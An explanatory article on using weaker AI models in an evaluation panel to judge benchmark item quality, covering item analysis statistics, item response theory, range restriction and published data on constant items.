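# Using weaker models to test the quality of AI benchmark items

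## Items, difficulty and discrimination

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task, together with its scoring rule, is an item. For a multiple-choice item, the rule is that the model's answer must match the key, the answer that counts as correct. For a programming item, the rule may be that the model's code must pass a set of automatic tests. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, and researchers rank models by score.

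An item helps rank models only if stronger models pass it more often than weaker ones. Suppose a team writes several hundred new items, and the best models it can get pass nearly all of them. The items may be sound questions on a subject these models have mastered. They may also leak their answers, so that almost any model could pass them, say because the right option is usually the longest of the four. The models whose answers are used to judge the items are called the panel. A strong-only panel, which contains only near-frontier models, can't distinguish a sound easy item from a leaky one, because the models pass both every time. A mixed panel also contains clearly weaker models. If the weak models fail an item that the strong ones pass, success on it depends on ability.

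Showing that an item is bad requires different evidence from showing that it does not separate today's best models. An item that separates weak models from middling ones still works as a test item, even if every leading model passes it. Examiners in schools and universities have long faced the same problem with their pupils, and the statistics they use to address it, known as item analysis, apply to AI models almost unchanged.

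### The response matrix

The analysis starts with a table in which each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell records how that model did on that item, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. The invented example below has six models, ordered from the strongest (A) to the weakest (F). The last three rows hold statistics that are explained after the table.

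| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass rate (p) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | |
| High minus low (D) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 | |
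| Item-rest correlation | undefined | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.79 | −0.40 | |

Models A, B and C all pass items 1, 2 and 3, so their results alone can't distinguish these items. Adding D, E and F shows that half the panel fails item 3, while only the two weakest models fail item 2. Item 1 is a constant item, which is one that every model passes or every model fails. All six models pass it, so we can't tell from their results whether it is very easy or gives its answer away. Only a still weaker model could help us tell.

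With three models and right-or-wrong scoring, an item's column of results can take only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms, so a benchmark of a thousand items must contain many identical columns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Learning More from Less* when they tried to shrink large benchmarks to a few representative items. With only a handful of models in the matrix, they write, "many distinct items become indistinguishable".

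Real matrices tend to have many more items than models. The Stanford collection has 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and 134 rows by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix real software bugs. Each SWE-bench row is a model plus its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it search files and run commands, so the model's apparent ability is partly due to the scaffold. Matrices can also be incomplete. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells have entries, because older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880 problems. The newest problems therefore have answers only from newer models, which tend to be stronger, so an item can end up with a strong-only panel unintentionally.

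### Pass rate and the high-low index

The pass rate, p, is the share of the panel that gets an item right. Testers often call it the difficulty index, even though a higher p means an easier item. *Interpreting Test Results*, a University of Texas at Austin guide for teachers, treats items with p above 0.90 as very easy and not worth reusing, and items with p below 0.20 as so hard that something may be wrong with them. It puts the best value for telling students apart slightly above the midpoint between chance and a perfect score, and gives 0.62 for a question with four options. However, *Comparison of Several Popular Discrimination Indices Based on Different Criteria* (Liu, 2008) cites simulations by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that put the best value for four options at about 0.74.

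Pass rate alone cannot identify a good item. Items 3 and 5 in the table both have p = 0.50, but the three strongest models pass item 3, while the two weakest models and one other pass item 5. The items differ in discrimination, which is how strongly success on an item rises with ability.

The simplest measure of it needs no more than subtraction. Rank the respondents by total score, take a high group and a low group of equal size, and compute

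D = p(high) − p(low),

where p(high) and p(low) are the pass rates in the two groups. D runs from −1 to +1. The usual group size is 27% of the respondents at each end, a figure that goes back to Truman Kelley in 1939. It is a compromise: smaller groups differ more sharply in ability, but their pass rates rest on fewer respondents. Nothing much hangs on the exact number. According to Liu, groups of 30% or even 50% give similar results when the sample is reasonably large. For the six models above, halves are the only sensible choice, and item 3 gets D = 3/3 − 0/3 = 1.00, while item 5 gets 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33.

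The most common rules of thumb for D come from Robert Ebel, who set them out in 1965:

| D | Ebel's reading |
|---|---|
| 0.40 and above | works very well |
| 0.30 to 0.39 | works reasonably well |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | marginal, needs revision |
| below 0.20 | poor, discard or rewrite |

Ebel based these bands on his own experience of selecting items, and some institutions use different ones. Florida State University, for example, tells its teachers that 0.3 is good and 0.6 very good. Nobody chose any of these figures with AI models in mind.

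A more serious problem with fixed thresholds is that easy items cannot reach them. Cal State East Bay's *Discriminative Item Analysis* finds the largest D an item could have, given how many respondents passed it, by adding the percentages passing in the high and low groups and, if the sum exceeds 100, subtracting it from 200. If everyone in the high group and 90% of the low group pass an item, the sum is 190, so the largest possible D is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. The item reaches that maximum because every failure came from the low group, yet Ebel's table still rates it "poor". A low D is therefore weak evidence against an easy item.

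### Correlation with the rest of the test

D throws away everyone in the middle of the ranking. The item-rest correlation uses the whole panel. For each model, add up its score on all the other items, the rest score, and then correlate that with its 1 or 0 on the item in question. With right-or-wrong scoring the ordinary correlation coefficient reduces to a form known as the point-biserial, which Le (2012), in *Item point-biserial discrimination*, gives as

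r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)).

M₁ is the mean rest score of the models that passed the item, M₀ is the mean rest score of those that failed it, and s is the standard deviation of the rest scores across the panel.

The total excludes the item itself because the item would otherwise correlate partly with itself. Passing the item adds one point to a model's total, which raises M₁ whether or not the item is related to ability. Le notes that this matters most in short tests. In the five-item example, item 2 has a correlation of 0.61 with the full total but only 0.25 with the rest score. For item 5, the models that pass and the models that fail have the same mean total, 3, so the correlation is zero and the item looks merely useless. When the item is removed from the total, the correlation is −0.40, which reveals that weaker models do better on it.

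The square root in the formula also lowers the correlation for easy items. It is 0.50 when half the panel passes and about 0.22 when 95% does. If every model passes an item, there are no failing models from which to calculate M₀, so the correlation is undefined. Software may print a zero for this missing value.

Teachers also apply roughly Ebel's bands to this correlation, and the Texas guide has the same cut-offs at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A clearly negative value deserves more attention than a low positive one. Liu lists wrong keys, ambiguous wording and unintended hints among the defects that can lead good students away from the official answer. For a multiple-choice item, the same correlation can be calculated for each option. The key should correlate positively with the rest score and each wrong option negatively, so a "wrong" option chosen mostly by strong respondents is a reason to check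 the key. Higher discrimination is not always better. In *Item Discrimination Indices*, a short 2002 note in Rasch Measurement Transactions, John Linacre points out that an item with extremely high discrimination may only repeat information that other items already provide.

Dozens of other indices exist, and the choice among them seems to matter little. Liu compared several on an English test that 1,059 pupils took at a Chinese high school, and recommended the point-biserial and a version of D that compares the top and bottom thirds.

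A low discrimination value doesn't always call for action either. The Texas guide warns that a test may need some very easy items to cover its subject, and that an item can correlate poorly with the total because it measures a different skill from the rest. Baylor College of Medicine's *Psychometrics 101* allows a pass rate of 1.00 and a discrimination of zero for an item meant to check that everyone has mastered something. Some benchmark items have that purpose. For example, an item that every good model passes is useful to a developer who wants to know that a model never gets a basic drug dosage wrong.

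### Item response curves

All these figures depend on who took the test. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in their teaching module *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, call this dependence a main shortcoming of the classical statistics, which work best when the sample resembles the people who will later sit the test. Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, goes further and treats D as a description of the sample rather than the item. A narrow spread of ability among respondents is enough to lower the correlations, an effect known as range restriction.

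Item response theory (IRT) is an attempt to describe the item separately from the sample. It assumes that each respondent has some level of ability, θ, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so that values beyond ±3 are rare. For each item there is then a curve giving the probability P of a right answer at every level of ability. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

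The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of passing. The parameter a is its discrimination, which sets the steepness of the curve; the slope at b is a/4. Some works, including *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989), multiply a by an extra constant of 1.7, so values of a from different sources need checking before comparison.

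When the curve is steep, a modest difference in ability around b greatly changes the chance of passing. With a = 2, a model one unit below b passes 12% of the time and a model one unit above it passes 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, they pass 38% and 62% of the time. As a approaches zero, the curve flattens until ability makes no difference to the chance of passing. A flat curve can lie at any height. An item that every model, however weak, can pass through a surface cue has a flat curve near the top. If a is negative, the curve falls, so stronger models are less likely to be marked correct. A wrong answer key can cause this, because strong models find the true answer and are marked wrong.

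An item's curve is steep over only part of the ability scale, and this causes most of the trouble with panels made up only of strong models. Harris observes that a steeper item discriminates more sharply but over a narrower range of ability. For example, an easy item with a = 2 and b = −2 has a steep curve, but models at θ = 1 and θ = 2 both pass it more than 99% of the time. Someone with only their answers could not tell this curve from a flat one. Item information, which measures how much an item contributes at each level of ability, is close to zero for this item at the top of the scale.

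Two further parameters deal with the ends of the curve. A respondent who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so the three-parameter model adds a lower limit, c, below which the curve does not drop. Harris gives values under 0.3 as typical. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit, d, for items that even the ablest respondents sometimes miss, through carelessness or because the item is defective:

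P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With c = 0 and d = 1 this is the two-parameter curve again.

Software has to estimate the IRT parameters from the response matrix, and IRT shares a limitation with the simpler statistics. LOGIST, the program Harris describes, cannot produce estimates for an item that every examinee passed or every examinee failed. It also needs about 1,000 examinees and 40 items. Benchmarks have more than enough items, but a matrix with 48 or 134 rows has far too few respondents.

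### From examinations to language models

Lord set out the basic ideas of IRT in a doctoral thesis published in 1952. Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic curves in technical reports of 1957 and 1958. In 1960, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter version, in which all items have the same slope. Testing agencies widely adopted the theory in the following decades.

Item response theory (IRT) reached language technology much later. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) believed they were the first to apply it there. They took 180 sentence pairs from a dataset that tests whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Just under 1,000 crowd workers labelled each pair. The researchers fitted IRT curves to the workers' answers, removed items whose curves fitted badly or were too flat,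 and used the rest as a scale for scoring computer systems. The spread in ability came from the workers, and the systems played no part in judging the items.

Lalor and colleagues also wrote that an item gives no meaningful information about how systems perform if every system passes it or every system fails it. This is true for comparing those systems, but it doesn't mean the item is faulty. Under their own method, a question that every system passed could still have a steep curve among the crowd workers.

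### How common saturation is

An item or benchmark is saturated when the best current models almost always pass it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks, most of them well known, but defined it somewhat differently, as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth highest model scores by the gap's estimated standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the top five models become impossible to tell apart. Because the index measures only how far apart the models' scores are, a benchmark can score high on it even when all five models do badly.

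By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or above. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The "nearly half" figure is less well supported than the order of the benchmarks, because it depends more on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the fifth scores 93%, their formula gives an index of 0.89, which is high saturation. Counting all 1,000 items gives 0.03. When they recalculated the index for their benchmarks using every item, the order stayed much the same (a rank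 correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion. A more informative result for item quality is that the 40 benchmarks with documented defects, such as wrong answers in the key or questions that had leaked into training data, were more saturated than the other 20. However, they were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9, and the study could not separate the effect of defects from the effect of age.

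Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. Models bunched near a benchmark's ceiling are good news if the benchmark is valid and they have mastered the task, but not if they exploited defects in the items. Five total scores per benchmark are not enough to tell which happened.

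## Why a strong-only panel cannot show item quality: the theory

Item statistics measure how results differ between models. In a panel of near-frontier models, all the models often get the same result on an item. When their results do differ, the models are so close in ability that the differences are mostly chance. Statistical software may still print a number in these cases, and it is easy to mistake that number for a measure of the item's quality.

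### Undefined is not zero

The item-rest correlation compares the models that passed an item with those that failed it, so for a constant item it is undefined.

A correlation of zero occurs when some models pass the item and others fail it, but those that pass do no better on the rest of the test than those that fail. With enough models, this is evidence against the item, whereas an undefined correlation isn't evidence either way, because no model on the panel failed the item.

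People easily confuse an undefined correlation with a correlation of zero. *Restricted Range*, an online statistics lesson, describes a hypothetical sample of students who all had the same high school grade average, and says the correlation with their college grades would "necessarily be 0.0". Strictly, that correlation would be undefined, because the high school averages don't vary. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions, avoids this mistake. Its 871 items include 40 that every model passed. The paper lists these as "non-estimable" and averages discrimination over the other 831, which gives 0.514. Counting the 40 as zeros would have lowered the average to 0.490 and raised the number of items classed as poor from 59 to 99.

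Many researchers treat a low item-rest correlation as a warning. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), for example, says that a near-zero or negative correlation suggests "a potentially problematic item". This is reasonable when the models differ enough to produce the correlation, but not when the zero is a placeholder.

A similar caution applies to the label "zero-information", which *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives to the constant items in a benchmark on Indian financial regulation. The paper counts how many pairs of models an item separates. If k of n models pass, the item separates k(n − k) pairs, so an item that all twelve of its models pass separates none. That result depends on which models were tested, because with one more, weaker model that fails the item, it would separate 12 × 1 = 12 pairs.

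The same gap in the data affects the curves fitted with item response theory (IRT). When every model passes an item, the fit keeps improving as the assumed difficulty, b, falls, so the estimate of b heads towards minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and removed all items whose results did not vary across their 192 models before fitting any curves. Software can keep the estimates in a plausible range by assuming in advance what typical items look like, but then the estimates for an item without variation come from that assumption.

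Nearly constant items have the same problem. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 items that each draw on several cognitive skills, plots estimated discrimination against difficulty and finds a tent shape, with high values in the middle and low ones at both ends. The paper calls this shape partly mechanical. Models hardly differ on the easiest and hardest items, so the data can't support a high discrimination estimate there, whatever the true slope is.

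### How a narrow panel shrinks a correlation

Even if a few models fail the item, so that a correlation exists, range restriction will lower it. Selection researchers know this effect from university admissions, where they see later grades only for the applicants who got in. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics book, shows it with 668 people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66, but the correlation is 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

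The size of the drop follows from a short derivation. Assume that scores on the item rise in a straight line with ability and scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere. Measure both in units of their standard deviation across all models, so that the slope of the line equals the full correlation, R, and the scatter has variance 1 − R². Now take a panel whose ability has a standard deviation of only u, say 0.3 of the full spread. The line and the scatter stay as they were. Ability now contributes a variance of u²R² to the item scores, out of a total of u²R² + 1 − R², and the correlation is the square root of that share:

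r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²).

With R = 0.6 and u = 0.3, the correlation r is about 0.22. By teachers' rules of thumb, this drop from 0.6 moves an item from the highest grade to marginal. With the same R and u = 0.1, r is 0.07. For the admission tests, where u was 0.51, the formula gives 0.41, close to the 0.43 in the data.

Judging a test by how well it orders the people it has already selected is an old mistake. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy", and finds that many studies of admission tests still report correlations that selection has shrunk and reach disappointing conclusions about the tests. A benchmark team that drops items because they fail to order six frontier models risks repeating this mistake. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports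 a similar effect in AI models. It compared raw accuracy on five benchmarks with an estimate of each model's general capability. On one benchmark the correlation was only 0.21, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of ability among the models tested.

For right-or-wrong items, the formula is only an approximation, because the chance of passing, P, follows an S-shaped curve and the variance around it, P(1 − P), shrinks as P nears 1. Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = −2, and ability across all models follows a normal distribution. The item's correlation with ability is then about 0.36. For a panel centred on θ = 2 with u = 0.3, the formula gives a correlation of 0.12, but calculating it from the curve gives about 0.02. The formula gives too high a value because it accounts for how narrow the panel is but not for its position on the flat top of the curve.

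It is tempting to run the formula backwards and recover R from r. Statisticians do this routinely, with a correction that goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903 and now usually carries the name of Robert Thorndike. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives it, with S for the full spread and s for the restricted one, as

R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²).

The correction turns the 0.02 in the example into less than 0.1, but the true value is 0.36. It also requires the spread of ability among all models, which a team with only strong models doesn't know.

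Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, tested the correction on yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated thousands of samples of 500 applicants, kept between the top 10% and the top 90% of each, and tried to recover the original correlation. When they kept 40% or fewer, the corrected correlation was on average about 0.05 too low for outcomes such as graduating or not. This modest bias matters less here than the samples they had to exclude because the selected group had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. With only the top tenth selected and a strong link between the test and the outcome, just three samples could be used. The stronger the link, the more uniformly the selected group succeeds. An easy item that separates models very well is therefore the most likely to be passed by every model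 in a strong-only panel, and no correction can work when all the results are the same.

### Information at one level of ability

Discrimination belongs to the whole curve, while item information depends on the level of ability:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information at ability θ depends on the slope of its curve there, aP(1 − P), and on the scatter in responses, P(1 − P). A steeper slope makes a small difference in ability easier to detect, and more scatter makes it harder. Squaring the slope and dividing by the scatter gives the information, a²P(1 − P). Information adds up over items, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total.

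The table compares the item from the last example with a blunter one of the same difficulty.

| Item | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = −2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| a = 0.5, b = −2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.026 |

At θ = −2 the steep item is one of the better items a benchmark could have. At θ = 2 it provides almost no information, and it would take about a hundred items like it to match what one provides at θ = −2. The difference comes entirely from the models' ability, since the item is the same in both columns.

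For strong models (second row), the blunt item is more than four times as informative as the sharp one, because its curve is still climbing slowly at θ = 2. A team that ranked its easy items by their usefulness to frontier models would therefore prefer the worse-made ones.

Whole benchmarks follow the same pattern. *The Price of Intelligence* adds up the information for each of the five benchmarks and finds that every total peaks below the 90th percentile of the models tested. The benchmarks therefore give the least information about the best models, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

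### A sound item against a giveaway

We can now put a number on how much a panel's results tell us about an item. Take the sound item with a = 1.5 and b = −2, and compare it with a giveaway, an item whose answer leaks so badly that any model passes it with probability 0.99. Three strong models, at θ = 1.5, 2 and 2.5, all pass. The likelihood ratio is the chance of this result if the item is the giveaway, divided by its chance if the item is sound:

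0.99³ / (0.995 × 0.998 × 0.999) = 0.970 / 0.991 ≈ 0.98.

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way, and 0.98 is hardly different. Even the direction of this small difference depends on the pass probability chosen for the giveaway. If that probability were 0.999, the ratio would be 1.006, which slightly favors the opposite conclusion.

Now give the item to three weak models, at θ = −3, −2 and −1, and suppose that they all pass too. The sound item would produce this result only rarely:

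0.99³ / (0.18 × 0.50 × 0.82) = 0.970 / 0.075 ≈ 13.

The evidence now favours the giveaway by 13 to 1. If the team thought beforehand that one item in ten leaks its answer, the probability that this item does is still about 10% after three strong models pass it, but 59% after three weak models do, which is high enough to justify having someone read the item. If instead the weakest of the three weak models fails and the other two pass, the evidence favours the sound item by 34 to 1.

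The same calculation for a few more items shows what each panel can and can't distinguish.

| Item | Chance that all three strong models pass | Chance that all three weak models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty (a = 3, b = 0) | 0.986 | below 0.001 |
| Sound and easy (a = 1.5, b = −2) | 0.991 | 0.075 |
| Easier, less steep (a = 1, b = −4) | 0.992 | 0.61 |
| Very easy (a = 1.5, b = −5) | above 0.999 | 0.94 |
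| Giveaway (0.99 for every model) | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Five quite different items are within three percentage points of each other in the strong column but spread over nearly the whole range in the weak column. However, the very easy sound item and the giveaway are still almost indistinguishable in the weak column, with a ratio of 1.03, because the three weak models are too strong for an item with b = −5. Weak models help only if some of them are weak enough to fail the item when it is sound.

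These figures overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, they make no allowance for guessing on the sound item. If it is a four-option question and the weakest models guess right a quarter of the time, all three weak models pass it 21% of the time, and the ratio drops from 13 to about 4.6. Second, multiplying the probabilities assumes that models of a given ability succeed or fail independently. Models from one family share training data and tendencies, so three of them passing an item is weaker evidence than three unrelated models passing it.

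A strong-only panel therefore leads a team into one of two errors, depending on its rule. If the team deletes items that don't discriminate between models, it deletes sound easy items along with the giveaways. If it keeps items that strong models answer correctly, reasoning that agreement with the key shows the item is clear and the key is right, it keeps the giveaways too. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because both kinds of item produce the same results.

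### Why IRT does not rescue a strong-only panel

IRT is meant to describe items separately from the sample. *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, an introductory textbook, calls item parameters "group invariant" and demonstrates this with an item of a = 1.27 and b = −0.39. One group of examinees has abilities between −3 and −1, and another has abilities between +1 and +3. Fitting a curve to either group's results gives the same a and b. The book concludes that we can estimate the whole curve "from any segment of the curve". If that held for AI models, six frontier models would work as well as any others for estimating an item's parameters.

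The demonstration works because the item is not very easy for the strong group. The pass rate rises from about 85% for the group's weakest members to about 99% for its strongest, so their results still show a visible bend. The sound item with b = −2 is much easier, and its pass rate rises only from 99.5% at θ = 1.5 to 99.9% at θ = 2.5. At θ = 2, we would expect about one failure per 400 models tested, which is more frontier models than anyone has.

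High on the curve, the chance of failing is close to exp(−a(θ − b)), so results at one level of ability depend on the slope a and the difficulty b only through the product a(θ − b). The first three items in the last table have slopes of 3, 1.5 and 1 and difficulties of 0, −2 and −4. At θ = 2 the product is 6 for all three, so they have exactly the same pass rate. To tell them apart, we need results at clearly different abilities, including some near the difficulty of the item, where passes and failures are both common.

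The software can still produce difficulty estimates that look precise. Some programs estimate a slope and an intercept, then calculate difficulty from the ratio of the intercept to the slope. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which fits such curves to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, points out that a slope near zero makes this an "unstable extrapolated ratio". A single such item can dominate the average difficulty of a whole subject.

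The textbook warns that estimates will vary with the size of the sample and the quality of the data, and that invariance fails for examinees "from a population for which the test is inappropriate". Invariance means that an item's true curve doesn't change when different models take the test, but a given panel may still be unable to find that curve. *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement*, an introduction to the simplest form of IRT, gives the example of a group of preschoolers, who could tell us very little about the difficulty of mathematics items meant for astrophysicists. Astrophysicists would tell us just as little about the difficulty of items on naming shapes.

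Researchers who apply IRT to AI tend to qualify the textbook claim that item estimates don't depend on who is tested. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) calls its item indicators "populational", meaning that their values may change when the set of AI systems changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and cautions that its estimates may not carry over to larger frontier models. A weak-only panel has the same limitation as a strong-only one, but for hard items instead of easy ones.

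Tests of people show similar differences between groups. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) examined a set of Cambridge reading items whose mean discrimination was 0.414 at the intermediate B1 level and 0.239 at C2, the most advanced. The cause of this drop is harder to isolate, because the items differ between levels as well as the people.

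### The opposite error: a panel that is too wide

When a panel includes weak models, choosing items by item-rest correlation can favor items that don't help rank the strongest models. Suppose a panel has ten frontier models, ten very weak ones and nothing in between. An item that all the frontier models pass and all the weak ones fail will have an item-rest correlation close to 1, so it would be picked first. It separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 possible pairs of models, but none of the 45 pairs of frontier models.

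If the panel's spread is greater than the population's, u is above 1 and the correlation is inflated, which is the reverse of range restriction. *Direct Selection* calls this range enhancement and shows that it happens when researchers recruit from both ends of a distribution and leave out the middle. With a population correlation of R = 0.6 and u = 2, the formula gives a panel correlation of 0.83.

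Two distant clusters also make it hard to tell what an item measures, because they differ in many ways besides the ability in question. For example, if the weak models can't follow the formatting instructions, they will fail every item, including giveaways, and every item will appear to discriminate. A panel with models spread along the scale has less of this problem, because the models in the middle can follow instructions and still vary in ability.

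Comparisons between whole benchmarks show how much the choice of models can change a correlation. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) found that two benchmarks often rank a wide range of models in much the same order but disagree about the few at the top. *BenchScope* (2026) found that in a selected group of 188 models, scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other. Across models of widely different sizes, the correlation was about +0.5. The paper attributes most of the reversal to the mix of model sizes. Both correlations are valid, but the positive one applies when deciding whether to move from a small model to one ten times larger, and the negative one when choosing within a group like the 188.

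An item's correlation in a mixed panel is therefore evidence about whether the item is sound. Determining whether it separates the leading models requires those models' own results or the item information at their ability level.

### Does only the frontier matter?

Some researchers would say that the second of these is all that counts. The fullest version of the argument comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI evaluation. They define the validity of a benchmark as a weighted sum of the discriminating power of its items. Writing b for an item's difficulty and F for the capability of frontier models, the power of one item is

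d = φ(b − F) × (1 − z).

The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item counts most when its difficulty matches the frontier and less the further it lies above or below. The quantity z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become because it leaked into training data or because developers tuned their models to the benchmark. As F rises, any fixed easy item contributes less. Valid signal becomes concentrated in items near the frontier, which only scarce and expensive experts can write.

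This account is right for ranking the leading models, and it agrees with the information formula, where P(1 − P) also peaks when ability equals difficulty. Such a measure is useful because running items that every leading model passes costs money and doesn't change their order. Akhtar and colleagues had a similar reason for limiting their saturation index to the top few models. They worried that a longer list would mix frontier and non-frontier models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to a single target model. Its method runs each item on that model repeatedly and keeps the items the model passes about half the time, because an item of given slope is most informative about the model at that pass rate.

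The formula's "validity" value does not distinguish the sound easy item from the giveaway. Both look far too easy for frontier models, so φ is close to zero for both, and they get the same low value. That is correct for ranking the leading models, since neither item helps, but it doesn't show which item is faulty. The factor z doesn't make up for this, because an answer can stick out as the longest option even in an item that no developer has seen. Esposito and Zhang do allow for such artefacts, but in a separate bias term that their measure of validity leaves out.

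Their formula also has no term for slope. Any unleaked item whose difficulty matches the frontier gets full marks, even if its wording is so ambiguous that success on it barely depends on ability. A team using the formula would still need another way to check that its frontier items work. The paper's data come from a platform that hires professionals to produce and evaluate AI training data, and show that pay premiums for tasks in the hardest quarter are about 28 percentage points above those in the easiest. This is evidence about what hard items cost to write, but it doesn't test whether they contain the valid signal. The paper derives that claim from the assumed shape of φ.

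So the frontier-only view is adequate for a team that cares only about the current order of the top five models. Most benchmarks have other uses. People quote scores as levels ("95% on medical questions"), and a level means little if a tenth of the items can be answered from unintended clues. These clues are also evidence of how the items were written, since a writer who habitually makes the right option the longest will do so on hard items too. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* draws a related distinction between annotating a benchmark to cover a subject and annotating it to separate systems. Annotating for coverage provides "descriptive completeness rather than measurement power", and a benchmark may need both.

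Weaker models can't help much with the hardest items. Every configuration tested so far has failed the hardest items in *GIM*, which the paper describes as an "above-frontier reserve" that will discriminate between models once they improve. Some of these items may instead be impossible or have a wrong key. A weaker model will almost certainly fail them too, so its result adds almost nothing. Until stronger models arrive, only people who know the subject can check these items.

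## What published answer data show about uninformative items

Several recent papers publish item statistics from real response matrices. In most of them, the panel is the set of models the researchers wanted to rank. The share of items that distinguish between these models varies widely across benchmarks. Some published scores are detailed enough to show how much the choice of models matters.

### How many items are constant

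The benchmark on Indian financial regulation in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* has 406 questions about passages from official documents. All twelve models tested passed the same 143 questions and failed the same 5, so 148 items (36.5%) had the same result for every model. The art history benchmark *EduArt* also tested twelve models, but only 40 of its 871 items (4.6%) had the same result for every model.

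Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, found a higher share than either. All six models in their item analysis got the same score on 153 (46.4%) of the benchmark's 330 multiple-choice problems, which are about the results of real materials science experiments. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* had much larger panels and found hardly any such items. Its panels were 72 models from after June 2024, which answered 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, and 66 models from before November 2023, which answered 567 items from MMLU, the older and easier test that MMLU-Pro builds on.

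| Source | Panel | Items | Constant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6 models scoring 45–55% | 330 | 153 (46.4%) |
| *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* | 12 models scoring 75–90% | 406 | 148 (36.5%) |
| *EduArt* | 12 models scoring 29–83% | 871 | 40 (4.6%) |
| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, MMLU-Pro | 72 newer models | 1,000 | 22 (2.2%) |
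| The same paper, MMLU | 66 older models | 567 | 0 |

Panel size can't explain the difference between the two panels of twelve, although an item is generally more likely to be failed by at least one model when more models take it. Some of the difference comes from scoring, because several formats in *EduArt* give partial credit, which makes identical scores rarer. Among the single-answer multiple-choice items, which give no partial credit, 37 of 370 (10%) are constant. This is still far below 36.5%, most likely because of the spread of ability among the models, whose scores on those 370 items run from 28.6% to 96.5%.

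The Indian panel was also supposed to be broad, but its three small models, which ran on a laptop-class graphics card, didn't do much worse than the others. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, came sixth of the twelve, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, which is thirty times its size. A small model is not necessarily a weak respondent, so a team that wants a mixed panel has to check the scores.

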